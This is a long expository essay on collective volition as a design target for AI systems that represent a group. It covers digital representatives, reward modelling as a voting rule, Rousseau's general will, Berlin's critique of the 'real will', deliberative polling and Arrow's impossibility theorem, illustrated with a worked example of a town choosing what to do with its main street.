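# Collective volition and collective intelligence as design targets for AI systems that speak for a population

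## What it means for an AI to speak for a population

Collective volition is what a group wants as a group, according to some stated account of how that follows from what its members want. The best-known version in political philosophy is Jean-Jacques Rousseau's general will, from the eighteenth century. In 2004 the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky proposed another version as the goal for a very powerful machine. More modest systems already draft common statements for groups that disagree, fill in surveys in place of the public, or argue in a discussion for someone who is absent. Collective intelligence is a separate concept, the ability of a group to reach correct judgements or good solutions.

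A hypothetical town of 100 residents must decide whether to close its main street to cars (C), charge drivers a toll (T) or leave the street open (O). When the council asks for first choices, 40 residents name C, 35 name O and 25 name T. The council then instructs an AI system to speak for the town. What should the system output?

Three different summaries fit the same ballots. An AI could say "The town wants the street closed" because that was the most popular choice, though 60 residents picked something else. It could also say "Most residents want to restrict cars", which is true of 65 people if a toll counts as a restriction, or "Most residents want to let cars through", which is true of 60 if a toll counts as letting them through.

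"What the town thinks" can mean residents' stated preferences, their informed preferences, or their judgements of fact. The ballots record stated preferences. Informed preferences are what residents would say if they knew more, for instance how much traffic a closure would push into the side streets. Judgements of fact, such as whether the shops would lose trade, can be wrong in a way that wants cannot. Baum (2020), in *Social Choice Ethics in Artificial Intelligence*, draws a similar distinction between two reasons for consulting many people: people should have a say in decisions that affect them, and crowds produce better results. The second reason is circular unless the standard for "better" comes from somewhere other than the crowd's own views.

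*AI-Facilitated Collective Judgements* (Revel and Pénigaud, 2025) argues that the collective will, what the town wants as a town, does not exist independently of the procedures that represent it. Equally defensible voting rules can pick different winners from the same ballots. People also vote differently in secret than in public, and there is no neutral basis for calling either vote the real one. The paper still holds that a reasonable representation of the public has to respond when opinion changes, though it remains one interpretation among several.

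### Language models and fine-tuning

Most of these systems run on language models, which are programs that take in text and predict what text is likely to come next. Repeating this many times produces whole answers. Engineers first train a model on a very large body of writing, adjusting the numbers inside it, called parameters, to improve its predictions. The text a user then supplies is called the prompt, and it does not change the parameters. Fine-tuning is a further, shorter round of training on chosen examples, which adjusts the parameters again so that the output more closely resembles those examples.

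*Language Agents as Digital Representatives in Collective Decision-Making* (Jarrett, Pîslar and colleagues, 2025) describes a digital representative as a language model that expresses one particular person's preferences in a group decision. Small groups in the United Kingdom wrote opinions on political questions, read a machine-drafted consensus statement and wrote critiques of it. The researchers fine-tuned models on these texts to write the critique that a given participant would have written. One participant had accepted a wealth tax but feared that a severe one would drive the wealthy abroad. Without fine-tuning, the larger model wrote a critique questioning why the tax should exist at all. After fine-tuning, its critique accepted the tax and warned against making it so severe that people left. A smaller fine-tuned model produced only a bland line of agreement.

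Developers also fine-tune language models on people's choices between outputs. *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback* (Conitzer, Freedman and colleagues, 2024) describes how this works in reinforcement learning from human feedback. Engineers use people's stated preferences to train a second model, the reward model, which can score any output. They then adjust the language model towards outputs that score well.

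### One resident and the whole town

If the system predicts how one resident, Ana, will answer a question, the council can check the prediction by asking her. *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion* (Park, Zou and colleagues, 2024) made this comparison for 1,052 American adults, using questions from a long-running social survey. Models that received only a person's demographic details matched that person's answers 60.4% of the time. Adding a two-hour interview and other survey answers raised the figure to 72.8%. When the participants answered again two weeks later, they matched their own first answers 79.5% of the time.

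A model can score well while capturing very little that is specific to Ana. In the same study, predicting the sample's most common answer for everyone would have been right 59.3% of the time, almost as often as the demographic models were. *Digital Twins as Funhouse Mirrors* (2025) reports an accuracy of 0.748 for "digital twins", models built to imitate particular people from rich personal data, against 0.746 for models built from demographics alone. Random answers scored 0.629 on the same measure. *Large Language Models as Digital Twins* (2026), which tested predictions of personality questionnaires, likewise found that the predictions of models with low average error often stayed close to what one would expect of people in general.

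The town example shows that a model can do better on one target while doing much worse on the other. A model that predicted C for every resident would be correct for 40 of the 100, but it would badly misrepresent the town's overall split. Assigning 40 Cs, 35 Os and 25 Ts at random would reproduce that split exactly, but the assignments would be correct for only 34.5 residents on average (40 × 0.40 + 35 × 0.35 + 25 × 0.25).

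The council can also check a predicted tally by holding a ballot. *Large Language Models and Augmented Democracy* (Gudiño-Rosero, 2026) reports such a test with data from Brazil's 2022 presidential election. Volunteers chose between pairs of proposals from the two main candidates' programmes, and adding model predictions to a random sample of the volunteers gave a better estimate of the whole group's preferences than the sample alone.

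No ballot can check the further step from the tally to "the town wants C". Gudiño-Rosero distinguishes a personal twin, which can be held to the preferences its person has expressed, from a collective twin, which has to bring differing views together while keeping their diversity. Ana can read a prediction of her vote and reply that it is wrong. But if 60 residents object to "the town wants the street closed", their objection does not settle whether the sentence is false, because 40 of their neighbours disagree with them.

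An acceptable result for the group also doesn't prove that the system represented each member well. Jarrett and colleagues propose judging digital representatives by whether the process produces outcomes as good for the participants as if they had taken part themselves. When the researchers replaced one person's critique with a model's, an automated rater found the final statement about equally close to the original whichever model wrote the critique. They suspect that the drafting system tended to disregard outlying critiques anyway. A second measure, predicted agreement with the final statement, did identify the weaker models. Both measures were automated, and the researchers accept that the firmest test of a representative is whether the person it represents endorses it.

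### Six choices in every design

Whoever builds the town's system has to decide who counts, what to ask them, whether to extrapolate from their answers, how to combine the answers, whether to output one voice or several, and whether the output informs the council or binds it. Baum groups these problems under standing, measurement and aggregation, and argues that designers cannot "let the AI figure it out". Participants in a process can change who gets to take part, but there has to be an initial set of participants to make that change. American women, for example, first gained the vote through the votes of men.

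Even in a town of 100, it is unclear who counts as part of the population. The figure might or might not include children, and it leaves out people who run shops there but live elsewhere, as well as everyone who will move in later. Excluding children would leave out many people, since about a quarter of humanity is under 15. When a population is too large to consult in full, Conitzer and colleagues suggest borrowing methods for selecting representative citizens' assemblies, but someone must still decide what the sample should resemble.

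The system also needs evidence of what people want. A ballot with three options can exclude the view of a resident who would close the street only on Saturdays, and someone has to choose those options. Relying on behaviour instead isn't neutral either. Baum imagines an environmentalist who drives fast. A system that records her driving and one that asks her how she ought to drive will attribute opposite values to her, and each has some claim to be right. Real studies also produce conflicting results. A review of 41 studies of how much people discount future gains and losses found annual rates from −6%, which values the future above the present, to infinity, which gives the future no value. Much of that spread appears to come from differences in how the studies measured discounting.

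Extrapolation means inferring what people would want under better conditions, such as more knowledge or longer reflection. A deliberative poll actually creates some of those conditions. Organisers question a representative sample, let its members learn and argue, and question them again. Even so, as Revel and Pénigaud point out, the result describes a hypothetical public, since the other residents never went through the process. If a machine computes the result without holding the poll, its answer is even further from anything people have said. Conitzer and colleagues ask whether the "true" values behind such corrections to what people say exist, and whether someone could use the corrections to remove inconvenient feedback. The second worry seems to me more pressing when a council already has a favourite option.

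An aggregation rule turns many individual preferences or judgements into one result for the group. Counting first choices gives the town C, but a rule that also counts second choices may not. Developers often choose a rule without saying so. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026) shows that, under idealised conditions, ordinary reward modelling ranks outputs as the Borda count does, a voting rule from the eighteenth century. An output's Borda score is the probability that a randomly drawn person prefers it to a randomly drawn alternative. The rule favours outputs that many people find acceptable over outputs that some love and others hate. Many engineers clean the data by first reducing each comparison to its majority verdict, in which case the same training instead ranks outputs by how many head-to-head contests they win. A language model fine-tuned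 in either way therefore already combines its raters' opinions before any resident of the town uses it.

Although the street can be in only one state at a time, the system can report several of the residents' views. It could output a slate, a short list of statements chosen so that each sizeable part of the group has one that represents it. Revel and Pénigaud describe a method that guarantees representation to any group with sufficiently similar views that makes up at least 1/k of the population, where k is the number of statements. With three statements, the threshold in the town is just over 33 residents, so the 25 who want a toll are not guaranteed representation. Adding a fourth statement lowers the threshold to exactly 25, which gives them that guarantee.

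In *Democratic AI is Possible*, Ovadya, Redman and colleagues (2024) distinguish several levels of power that an authority can give a democratic process. At the lowest level, the authority can interpret the result as it likes. At the next, the result takes effect unless the authority amends or vetoes it under rules fixed beforehand. Above that, the result is binding. They warn that binding an authority to a poorly run process can be worse than leaving it free to decide. Revel and Pénigaud reject all binding uses of machine-made collective judgements. They would use these judgements as compasses, which indicate possible directions without prescribing a route, because if an output were taken to be exactly what the people want, opponents would have nothing to contest.

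### Reporting, drafting and standing in

An AI system can report a group's views, as a summary of ballots does. It can also draft text for the group to vote on, or answer or act in the group's place. Members have less chance to object in each successive role. They can reject a draft before it counts as theirs, but they may never learn what the system said in their place.

*Habermolt* (Low, Duys and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes two ways an AI can stand in for people. In a simulated public, a language model plays the members of a population, and the people it imitates have no way to correct it. On the paper's own platform, also called Habermolt, an agent interviews its user, keeps a written memory of the user's views and joins discussions alone, and the user can later edit or withdraw what it wrote. Opinions that agents composed from memory resembled one another more (an average similarity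 of 0.745) than those that followed an interview on the topic (0.649), although only 33 opinions followed such an interview. In one discussion, 36 of 54 opinions opened with the same phrase. The model's own habits may have filled gaps in the memory.

People seem to prefer having their own agent to sharing a single AI that listens to everybody. In *Scaling public input on AI policy with pluralistic agents* (Anthis, Burke and colleagues, 2026), 746 participants divided a budget using three methods. Average satisfaction was 7.6 out of 10 when participants joined the discussion themselves, 6.9 when they sent an agent, and 6.1 when a single AI interviewed them and wrote the policy. The other members of each group were invented characters played by AI, so the ratings measure how representation felt to one person, not whether a real group got what it wanted. In a separate experiment with only simulated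 people, agents instructed to write at length or to cooperate less pulled the final budget closer to their own person's preference. Two residents with identical views could therefore have unequal influence because they instructed their agents differently.

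## The general will and later ideas of what a public really wants

The council in the example asked each resident which option they preferred. Jean-Jacques Rousseau, the Genevan philosopher, thought this was the wrong question for a people making its own laws. He wanted to know how people who depend on one another can live under common laws and still be free. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jean Jacques Rousseau*, his answer is that a state is legitimate only if the general will of its members guides it. If the law expresses a will that every citizen shares, citizens who obey it are obeying themselves.

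In *The Social Contract* (1762), Rousseau distinguishes the general will from the will of all. The will of all is "no more than a sum of particular wills", each of which takes private interest into account, while the general will considers only the common interest. In the chapter *Whether the General Will Is Fallible*, he derives the general will by taking away from the particular wills "the pluses and minuses that cancel one another", which leaves the general will as the sum of the differences. He does not explain the arithmetic, and at least two readings fit the text.

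On one reading of Rousseau's general will, private interests behave like random error. Suppose a town is deciding how many hours a week to close its main street, and 20 would serve it best. A café owner with outdoor tables asks for more, and a plumber with a van asks for less. If these deviations are independent, have no overall bias towards more or fewer hours, and have a typical size of 10 hours, the average of 100 answers will typically be off by only one hour (10/√100). The same model helps explain Rousseau's warning about factions. If the residents vote as four equal blocs, each with its own shared interest, the typical error rises to five hours (10/√4), and if one bloc dominates, it rises to ten. Rousseau writes that once factions form there are only as many votes as there are associations, and that if factions must exist, it is best to have many of them and keep them equal. But the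 model depends on private interests having no overall bias. If most residents drive to work, their interests will pull the average down even without a faction.

The second reading starts from a note in which Rousseau writes that the agreement of all interests "is formed by opposition to that of each". Suppose each of the 100 residents would like a toll that everybody else pays. Every exemption then has one supporter and 99 opponents, so only a toll without exemptions survives. The claims to special treatment cancel, and no averaging is needed. This fits Rousseau's demand that the general will "must both come from all and apply to all". But it does little to help the town choose between a closure, a toll and an open street, since each could apply to everyone.

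### The mistaken minority and the forbidden representative

In *Voting*, a chapter in the last book of *The Social Contract*, Rousseau says that an assembly asks its members whether a proposed law conforms to the general will, not whether they approve of it. Each vote is an opinion on that question. When the opinion contrary to his own wins, he writes, this proves "neither more nor less than that I was mistaken". He adds that if his own opinion had prevailed, he would have achieved the opposite of what he willed, and he would not have been free.

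The inference works only if the majority is a good judge of the common interest. Rousseau immediately adds that all the qualities of the general will must still reside in the majority, and that when they do not, there is no liberty whichever side a person takes. He does not say who could tell the citizens whether this condition holds. Some philosophers have tried to establish whether it holds by using Condorcet's jury theorem, an eighteenth-century result about when majorities are likely to be right.

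Widespread agreement doesn't prove what a public really wants either. Rousseau took near-unanimity in a free assembly as a sign that the general will was dominant, but he knew that frightened people also agree. His example was the Roman senators under the emperor Otho, who cursed Otho's rival Vitellius while making a deafening noise so that, if Vitellius ever became their master, he could not know what each of them had said.

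The notorious phrase "forced to be free" comes from an earlier chapter, *The Sovereign*, where Rousseau applies it fairly narrowly, to people who want the rights of citizens without the duties. He argues that the social contract would be an empty formula if the community could not compel them. He calls this compulsion freedom because common laws protect each citizen from depending on any other individual. A driver who pays a toll because the law requires it, for example, is not at the mercy of a neighbour who owns the road. Combined with the doctrine of the mistaken minority, though, the phrase has the more troubling consequence that people forced to obey a law they voted against are still doing what they will.

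Rousseau's *Deputies or Representatives* denies that anyone can represent a people's will. A will, he argues, is either the same will or a different one, and "there is no intermediate possibility". Deputies can therefore be the people's stewards but not its representatives, and a law that the people has not ratified in person is no law. He thinks the English are wrong to believe they are free, except while they are electing their parliament. Rousseau does allow a people to delegate the power to carry out its laws. A people may also say that it now wills what a certain man wills, but not that it will want whatever he wants tomorrow. By that standard, a system that matched public opinion perfectly this year would gain no authority to speak for the public next year.

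Rousseau thought that a people always wills its own good but often fails to see it, so it needs a legislator to design its institutions and draft its laws. Ideally, the legislator would be a superior intelligence that understood human passions without feeling any of them and whose happiness did not depend on ours. But even this legislator would have no right to pass the laws, because nobody can be sure that a particular will agrees with the general will until the people have voted on it freely.

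Urbinati, in *Rousseau über die Risiken der Repräsentation des Souveräns*, rejects Rousseau's ban on representation and treats representation as a proper part of democratic politics rather than an expedient. But Urbinati keeps some of Rousseau's suspicion, because indirect systems make opinion more important than will, which gives unequal influence to those who can shape opinion and leaves many citizens as an audience.

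### A procedure or a fact about the common good

Scholars still disagree about what the general will is, and anyone who claims to report it needs to know. Procedural readings define it as whatever citizens choose in a vote that meets certain constraints. *Three General Wills in Rousseau* (2022) lists the usual ones: all citizens voice their own opinions in an assembly that excludes nobody, the motion concerns a matter that affects everyone, and the law applies to all and aims at a common good. Leo Strauss, who read Rousseau in roughly this way, thought the general will had so little moral content that, by its standard, cannibalism would be as just as its opposite.

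On the rival reading, the general will is a fact about what is good for the citizens in common, and a vote is at best evidence of it. Jacob Talmon compared the general will to a mathematical truth, Jon Mandle took it to be the hypothetical outcome of an idealised assembly, and Judith Shklar saw it as a will against inequality.

Hatch (2024) shows in *A Shared Capacity Account of Rousseau's General Will* that both readings have trouble explaining parts of Rousseau's text. If the general will were the result of a correct vote, Rousseau would not need to add that the majority must still have the general will's qualities. He also says that the general will survives when voters pursue private gain, and it is hard to see how it could if it depended on a procedure that those voters violate. The common-good reading easily explains both points, but it gives no good reason for everyone to vote. A wise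 parliament could serve the common good, and Rousseau would still call its laws void.

If the procedural reading is right, the town has no general will to report before the vote. A model might forecast the ballot accurately, but the forecast would not be the town's will. After a proper ballot, the only possible mistake would be a miscount. If the common-good reading is right, someone with enough knowledge could state the general will without asking any residents, and could tell a unanimous town that it was wrong. That person would have to give the town evidence about traffic, trade and health, because a vote count would not be enough.

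Rousseau once came close to the second view. In his *Discourse on Political Economy* (1755), he wrote that rulers need only be just to be sure of following the general will, and that a well-intentioned government rarely needs an assembly. *Three General Wills in Rousseau* argues that he had abandoned this position by 1762. In *The Social Contract*, legitimacy depends on citizens declaring the common good themselves, each drawing on a personal will directed towards it.

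Hatch's own proposal combines the two readings. Hatch takes a will to be a capacity to decide what to do in light of some idea of what is good, so a shared will needs both a shared aim and a shared way of deciding. A vote without a shared aim is no more a will than a coin toss. A shared aim is also not enough by itself. If one partner replaces a couple's television without telling the other, acting on an idea of their common good that both hold, the other may approve afterwards, but the couple did not make the decision together.

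Hatch also imagines someone who records a musician playing a few notes and later adds more. The finished piece may be a melody, but the musician only supplied material for it and did not play it. This seems the right worry to have about a system that collects opinions and composes a common statement from them. Residents take part in a decision when they can revise the statement and vote on it, rather than only answer questions that supply material for it. Hatch's interpretation fits more of Rousseau's text than either of its rivals, though it sets a standard that hardly any large state could meet. Rousseau made an allowance for Poland, where he accepted deputies on condition that they voted as their electors had instructed.

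### Bosanquet's real will and Berlin's objection

The British philosopher Bernard Bosanquet grounded the idea of a hidden common will in individual psychology. In *The Philosophical Theory of the State* (1899), he distinguished a person's actual will from their real will. The encyclopedia entry *Bosanquet, Bernard* summarizes the actual will as the desires we feel at the moment, which may harm us or clash with our other desires. The real will is what would wholly satisfy us.

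Bosanquet derived the real will by correcting what a person wants now against what the same person wants at other times, then adjusting the result to fit what other people want, once their wants have been corrected in the same way. For instance, Ana may vote to keep the street open because she has been late for work all week. But she also wants her children to walk to school safely and her neighbours to sleep, so after all these wants are weighed, her real will may be to close it. Bosanquet accepted that after enough correction we might not recognise our own will, although he held that every detail would follow from wishes we really have. Yudkowsky's coherent extrapolated volition is a modern idea that resembles Bosanquet's.

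Bosanquet then gave the state the task of reinforcing the real will through its laws. Sweet's *Liberalism, Bosanquet and the Theory of the State* collects the complaints that followed. One was that the state can do no wrong if the present can be judged only by its own standards. G.D.H. Cole thought the theory merely glorified the status quo.

The most influential attack on this way of thinking came from Isaiah Berlin. Berlin (1958), in *Two Concepts of Liberty*, a lecture given at Oxford, contrasted negative freedom, which is roughly a matter of how many doors stand open to a person, with positive freedom, which is a matter of being one's own master. The historian Quentin Skinner, in the London Review of Books' *A Third Concept of Liberty*, notes that Berlin's account of the "real" self echoes Bosanquet's wording almost exactly. Berlin's objection is that positive freedom can turn, by steps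 that each look reasonable, into a licence for coercion:

1. Each person has a real self, made up of rational or lasting aims, and an everyday self that often wants something else.
2. People are free when the real self governs what they do.
3. Other people can know what someone's real self wills even when that person does not.
4. The real self is part of something larger, such as a state or a class, and the true aims of its members do not conflict.
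5. Therefore those who make people act as their real selves will are not coercing them. They are making them free, however hard they resist.

The argument starts from two premises, 1 and 2, that sound harmless to anyone who has tried to give up smoking. It concludes that the people with the best education or the most insight "may exercise compulsion to rationalise the irrational section of society", as Berlin put it in a passage quoted in TheCollector's *Isaiah Berlin's Two Concepts of Liberty*. Berlin held that coercing people for their own good is still coercion and needs a defence as such, though he did not hold that it is always wrong. He used the phrase "monstrous impersonation" for equating what people would choose if they were different with what they actually choose. Anyone who equates the two can no longer learn from a protest, because under the theory the protest comes from the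 lower self.

The best reply is that people can be wrong about what they want, but this doesn't give anyone else authority over them. Charles Taylor argued in 1979 that I am not the final judge of whether one of my desires is getting in the way of my deeper purposes. But if people differ in what fulfils them, no official body could possess a general doctrine for correcting them. Premise 3 then fails in the form that a government would need. As a safeguard, Rousseau also forbids anyone to treat a draft as the general will before the people have voted on it. Berlin himself later wrote that positive liberty "is a valid universal goal", in an introduction quoted in Wikipedia's *Two Concepts of Liberty* (2010), and he counted democratic self-government as a fundamental human need.

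This reply still allows the council to estimate what Ana would want if she knew more, provided that she can reject the estimate and that the council does not treat it as her vote. It does not justify Bosanquet's state, which speaks for the real will without asking. Taylor's part of the reply may also be weaker than it was in 1979, because it was aimed at general doctrines, and a system that interviews every resident at length would not need one. The reply does not support Rousseau's account of the minority either. Citizens who lose a free vote have had their say, but on his account they still willed the law. It would be more accurate to say that they lost, and that a fair vote gives them a reason to obey.

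### Asking the public, and asking what it would think

Opinion polls do without the idea of a real self. George Gallup founded the American Institute of Public Opinion in 1935 and became known through the 1936 presidential election. The magazine *Literary Digest* predicted from more than two million postal ballots that Franklin Roosevelt would lose. Gallup used a far smaller sample, chosen to resemble the electorate, and correctly predicted that Roosevelt would win. He hoped that regular polls would let citizens guide their government between elections. In Rousseau's terms, such a poll measures something close to the will of all, because it collects separate opinions and respondents don't have to consider whether a policy would be good for everyone.

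Polls also count opinions that people have hardly thought about. In *Experimenting with a Democratic Ideal*, Fishkin and Luskin (2005) argue that primaries, referendums and polls have given the public more voice but reduced the deliberation behind decisions, since most citizens know and think remarkably little about politics. According to Participedia, an online catalogue of public participation methods, James Fishkin had proposed the deliberative poll as a remedy in 1988. It questions a random sample of people before and after they learn and argue about the issues.

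Fishkin (2018) describes how organisers try to inform participants fairly. An advisory committee whose members hold different views on the issue sets the agenda and prepares balanced briefing materials. Participants study the materials, question competing experts and discuss what to do.

McKinsey's *What the people think when they're really thinking* describes a case in China where more than 250 randomly recruited citizens spent a day discussing which public projects to fund. Local leaders expected them to back "image projects" such as a fancy town square and large highways, but after the discussion the citizens gave priority to sewage treatment for clean water, an environmental plan and a park, all of which were then built.

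It is less obvious what such a result shows about everyone else. According to Stanford University's *What is Deliberative Polling?*, the changes in opinion represent the conclusions that the public "would reach" with more information and engagement. The University of Houston's *Deliberative Polling* more cautiously describes what public opinion "might look like". Both statements are counterfactual, since they concern what the public would think if it had deliberated, and the rest of the population did not take part.

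Random selection supports part of the inference. If the organisers drew another 250 people at random and ran the same day with them, the share supporting a project would probably be similar. For a simple random sample of that size, the usual margin of error is about six percentage points either way. But this result applies to people who deliberate in small groups while everyone else carries on as before. The sample provides no evidence about what people would think if the whole population deliberated, because parties, newspapers and campaigners would then have every reason to fight over the briefing materials, and participants would meet people who had heard different experts.

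The public could also reach different informed opinions depending on the process. People might think differently after a week of discussion than after a day, or after a briefing that put costs first. A balanced committee makes these choices more fairly than the council would alone, but it still has to make them. The poll measures what people think after this particular process, so calling the result "what the public would think" is incomplete.

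Even so, the deliberative poll is much easier to defend than Bosanquet's real will, because actual people reached its conclusions and can explain why. A resident who took no part can answer that the experts would not have changed her mind, and the organisers cannot prove her wrong.

### A will that does not exist beforehand

In an essay published in French in 1985 and in English in 1987, the French political theorist Bernard Manin argued that people do not approach a political question with a complete and consistent set of preferences. Their information is partial and their wishes conflict, and they work out what they want partly by hearing arguments, including arguments against their first inclination. Manin therefore rejected the idea, suggested by talk of what the public would think, that its considered view already exists and that better conditions would bring it out. He held that a decision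 gets its legitimacy from the deliberation that formed it, in which everyone could take part, rather than from matching wills that people had from the start.

Niesen (2025), in a review of *La délibération politique*, a collection of Manin's work, discusses the essay as a break with Rousseau. Rousseau wrote that well-informed citizens would always reach a good decision if they "had no communication one with another", which leaves little room for persuasion. The break may be less sharp than it seems, because Rousseau's next sentence is about factions, so he may have been warning against private pacts rather than public argument. *Three General Wills in Rousseau* also describes his citizens proposing motions and weighing evidence. Manin's disagreement with Bosanquet is clearer, because if people's wishes are unsettled until they have argued about them, nobody can deduce their real will from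 those wishes in advance.

The historian Pierre Rosanvallon makes a similar claim about the people as a body. Everyone in a democracy accepts that power belongs to the people, but in a French essay on populism (2011) he calls the people an indeterminate power, because it is far from clear who or what they are as a social and political subject. In the English version, *A Reflection on Populism*, he writes that under universal suffrage the people "no longer have a shape" and become a number of equal and interchangeable votes. Representation has to construct a people that is fictitious in the legal sense. A majority does not remove this difficulty. In *The decentering of democracies*, Rosanvallon observes that democracies assume in practice that the general will coincides with the will of the majority, and that there has been little discussion of whether it does.

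The town's ballots also show only how many residents chose each option, and any majority requires grouping the toll with one of the other two. The residents who chose the toll may never have considered which of the two it resembles. If the council asked them, they would think about it and answer, but the question would partly shape their answer.

People's existing views still limit what a procedure can fairly return. If every resident firmly opposes running a motorway through the square, an output in favour of it misrepresents the town on any theory. Indeterminacy matters where people's views leave several results open, which is where a council most wants to hear that the public has already chosen. Critics can then object that the procedure left people out, misinformed them or counted some of them for more than others, but not that it distorted a will that did not yet exist. Residents can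 investigate each of those objections, unlike a claim about the town's true will.

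## When individual preferences do not add up to a group preference

The council's ballots recorded only first choices. Suppose the council now asks every resident to rank all three options, to find out more about what the town wants. The 40 residents who chose a closure put the toll second and the open street last (C > T > O). The 35 who chose the open street prefer a closure to a toll, perhaps because they think a toll reserves the road for people who can afford it (O > C > T). The 25 who chose the toll put the open street second (T > O > C).

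Majority votes on each pair of options now form a cycle. A closure beats a toll by 75 votes to 25, a toll beats an open street by 65 to 35, and an open street beats a closure by 60 to 40. Every resident's ranking is consistent, yet whichever option the council chooses, at least 60 of the 100 residents would prefer the same other option. The Marquis de Condorcet described this pattern, now called a Condorcet cycle, in 1785.

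With this cycle, the winner depends on the voting rule. With three options, a Borda count gives two points for each first place and one for each second place. The closure wins with 115 points (40 × 2 + 35 × 1), against 95 for the open street and 90 for the toll. A run-off between the top two eliminates the toll. Its supporters then move to the open street, which beats the closure by 60 to 40.

The council could also hold two votes in a row, with the winner of the first facing the remaining option in the second. Any of the three options can then win, depending on the order. If the council starts with the open street against the closure, the open street wins the first vote and then loses to the toll. Starting with the closure against the toll leads to the open street, and starting with the toll against the open street leads to the closure. Whoever sets the agenda therefore chooses the result,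 even though nobody's preferences change and every vote is counted correctly.

### Arrow's theorem

The American economist Kenneth Arrow asked in 1951 whether any rule could do better. He looked for a rule that turns individual rankings into a group ranking, and he wrote down what such a rule ought to satisfy. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Arrow’s Theorem* (2014) gives the conditions in what is now their standard form:

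1. Unrestricted domain: the rule returns a result for every possible combination of individual rankings.
2. Social ordering: the result is always a ranking, perhaps with ties, and never a cycle.
3. Weak Pareto: if everyone strictly prefers x to y, the group ranking puts x above y.
4. Non-dictatorship: there is no person whose strict preferences the group ranking always follows.
5. Independence of irrelevant alternatives: the group's ranking of x and y depends only on how individuals rank x against y.

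Arrow proved that when a finite group faces more than two options, no rule satisfies all five.

Majority voting on each pair meets every condition except social ordering. The Borda count always produces a ranking but violates independence. Suppose the 25 toll supporters move the open street from second place to first. No voter has changed how they rank the open street against the closure, but the open street rises to 120 points and overtakes the closure, which still has 115. Voters can also exploit this to manipulate the result. Toll supporters like the closure least, so they gain by pretending that the open street is their favourite. Borda reportedly replied to this objection that he had designed his scheme for honest people.

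The town's own rankings help to show why a cleverer rule would not solve the problem. One standard proof starts from a set of people who always get their way when they agree. Weak Pareto guarantees that everybody together is such a set. Suppose the closure supporters and the toll supporters together form another. They all prefer the toll to the open street, so the town must rank T above O. The rule still has to place C. If it puts C above O, the closure supporters get their way on that pair against everyone else. If it does not, then O is at least level with C, so T is above C, and the toll supporters get their way on that pair against everyone else. Under independence, the town's ranking of a pair depends only on how people rank that pair, so the same group gets its way whenever people divide like this over it. A further step extends this power to every pair. So any set of two or more people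 who always get their way contains a smaller set who also do. Repeating the argument leads to a single person, the dictator.

The theorem concerns rules that must handle every possible combination of rankings. Many combinations produce no cycle, so the theorem does not imply that every town has one. Duncan Black showed in 1948 that pairwise majority voting gives a consistent ranking when an odd number of voters have single-peaked preferences. Preferences are single-peaked when the options lie along a line and each voter likes an option less the further it lies from their favourite on either side. The town's preferences are not single-peaked along the apparent line from the open street through the toll to the closure, because the 35 open-street supporters prefer the closure to the toll. If they ranked the toll second instead, it would beat the closure by 60 to 40 and the open street by 65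 to 35, despite having the fewest first choices.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy cites evidence from List and colleagues (2013) that discussion sometimes moves people towards such a pattern, so a deliberative poll can do more than inform its participants. In the town, though, discussion would have to persuade 35 residents that a toll lies between an open street and a closed one, which they deny if their objection is that a toll favours the rich.

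Another way out is to question whether a group needs a consistent ranking. James Buchanan objected in 1954 that Arrow had applied to groups a standard of rationality that belongs to individuals. Arrow later answered that a consistent ranking makes the choice independent of the path that leads to it. The town's successive votes show how the path can determine the choice when there is no such ranking. Relaxing the requirement slightly doesn't help much. Allan Gibbard showed that if only the group's strict preferences have to be transitive, every rule that meets Arrow's other conditions creates an oligarchy. The group adopts any strict preference that all the oligarchs share, and each oligarch can block any strict preference of the group.

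Arrow's framework also uses only rankings, which do not show whether a resident finds their second choice nearly perfect or barely tolerable. If residents instead grade each option as good, acceptable or bad, the council can rank the options by their median grades. With an odd number of voters, this method satisfies all five conditions, reworded for grades. Arrow acknowledged this possibility in a 2012 interview. But the method requires people to mean roughly the same thing by "acceptable". If their thresholds differ widely, the grades carry no more information than the rankings did, and a theorem closely related to Arrow's applies.

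### Strength of preference

The economist John Harsanyi proved in 1955 that, under certain assumptions, a group's preferences must take the form of a sum. His theorem concerns lotteries over outcomes, such as an even chance of a street being closed or left open. Suppose each resident's preferences over lotteries satisfy the axioms of expected utility theory. Then we can assign each outcome a number, its utility for that resident, so that the resident prefers whichever lottery has the higher average utility. For example, a resident who likes a closure best and an open street least might be indifferent between a guaranteed toll and a coin toss between a closure and an open street. If the closure has utility 1 and the open street 0, the toll has utility 0.5.

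Harsanyi assumed that the group's preferences satisfy the same axioms, and that the group is indifferent between two lotteries whenever every member is. It follows that, apart from a constant, the group's utility for an outcome x is a weighted sum of its members' utilities:

U(x) = w₁u₁(x) + w₂u₂(x) + … + wₙuₙ(x)

Because the group is indifferent whenever all its members are, its utility can depend only on theirs. For both the group and each member, the utility of a lottery is the average utility of its possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities. Only a linear relation preserves these averages, so the group's utility must be a weighted sum of the members' utilities, up to a constant. If the group also prefers whatever some members prefer and no member opposes, we can choose weights that are all positive.

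The theorem does not determine the weights, and choosing them requires a comparison between people. Ana's choices between lotteries show how strongly she prefers a closure to a toll relative to her other preferences, but not whether she cares more than her neighbour does. Suppose every resident has utility 1 for their first choice, 0.5 for their second and 0 for their last. With equal weights, the closure wins with 57.5, ahead of the open street (47.5) and the toll (45). These totals are half the Borda scores. Now suppose the toll supporters live on the street and have twice as much at stake, so their utilities count double. The order reverses, with the toll at 70, the open street at 60 and the closure at 57.5. Neither the ballots nor any choices between lotteries could show whether doubling was right.

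Arrow rejected such comparisons because he saw no sense in adding one person's utility to another's. Amartya Sen later proved that measuring how strong each person's preferences are does not avoid the impossibility if those strengths cannot be compared between people. Yet some comparisons seem unavoidable. A resident who can reach the pharmacy only by car has more at stake than one who would drive two minutes further, and a council that refused to consider this would treat unequal stakes as equal. Rough comparisons of this kind are possible, but they need evidence about people's lives, and residents who know that strength of preference counts have a reason to exaggerate.

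The assumption that a group should obey expected utility theory can also be disputed. Peter Diamond objected in 1967 that if two people have equal claims to something indivisible, tossing a coin for it seems fairer than giving it to one of them outright. Harsanyi's sum gives both procedures the same score when the two people have equal weights and equal utilities.

### Riker's conclusion and Mackie's reply

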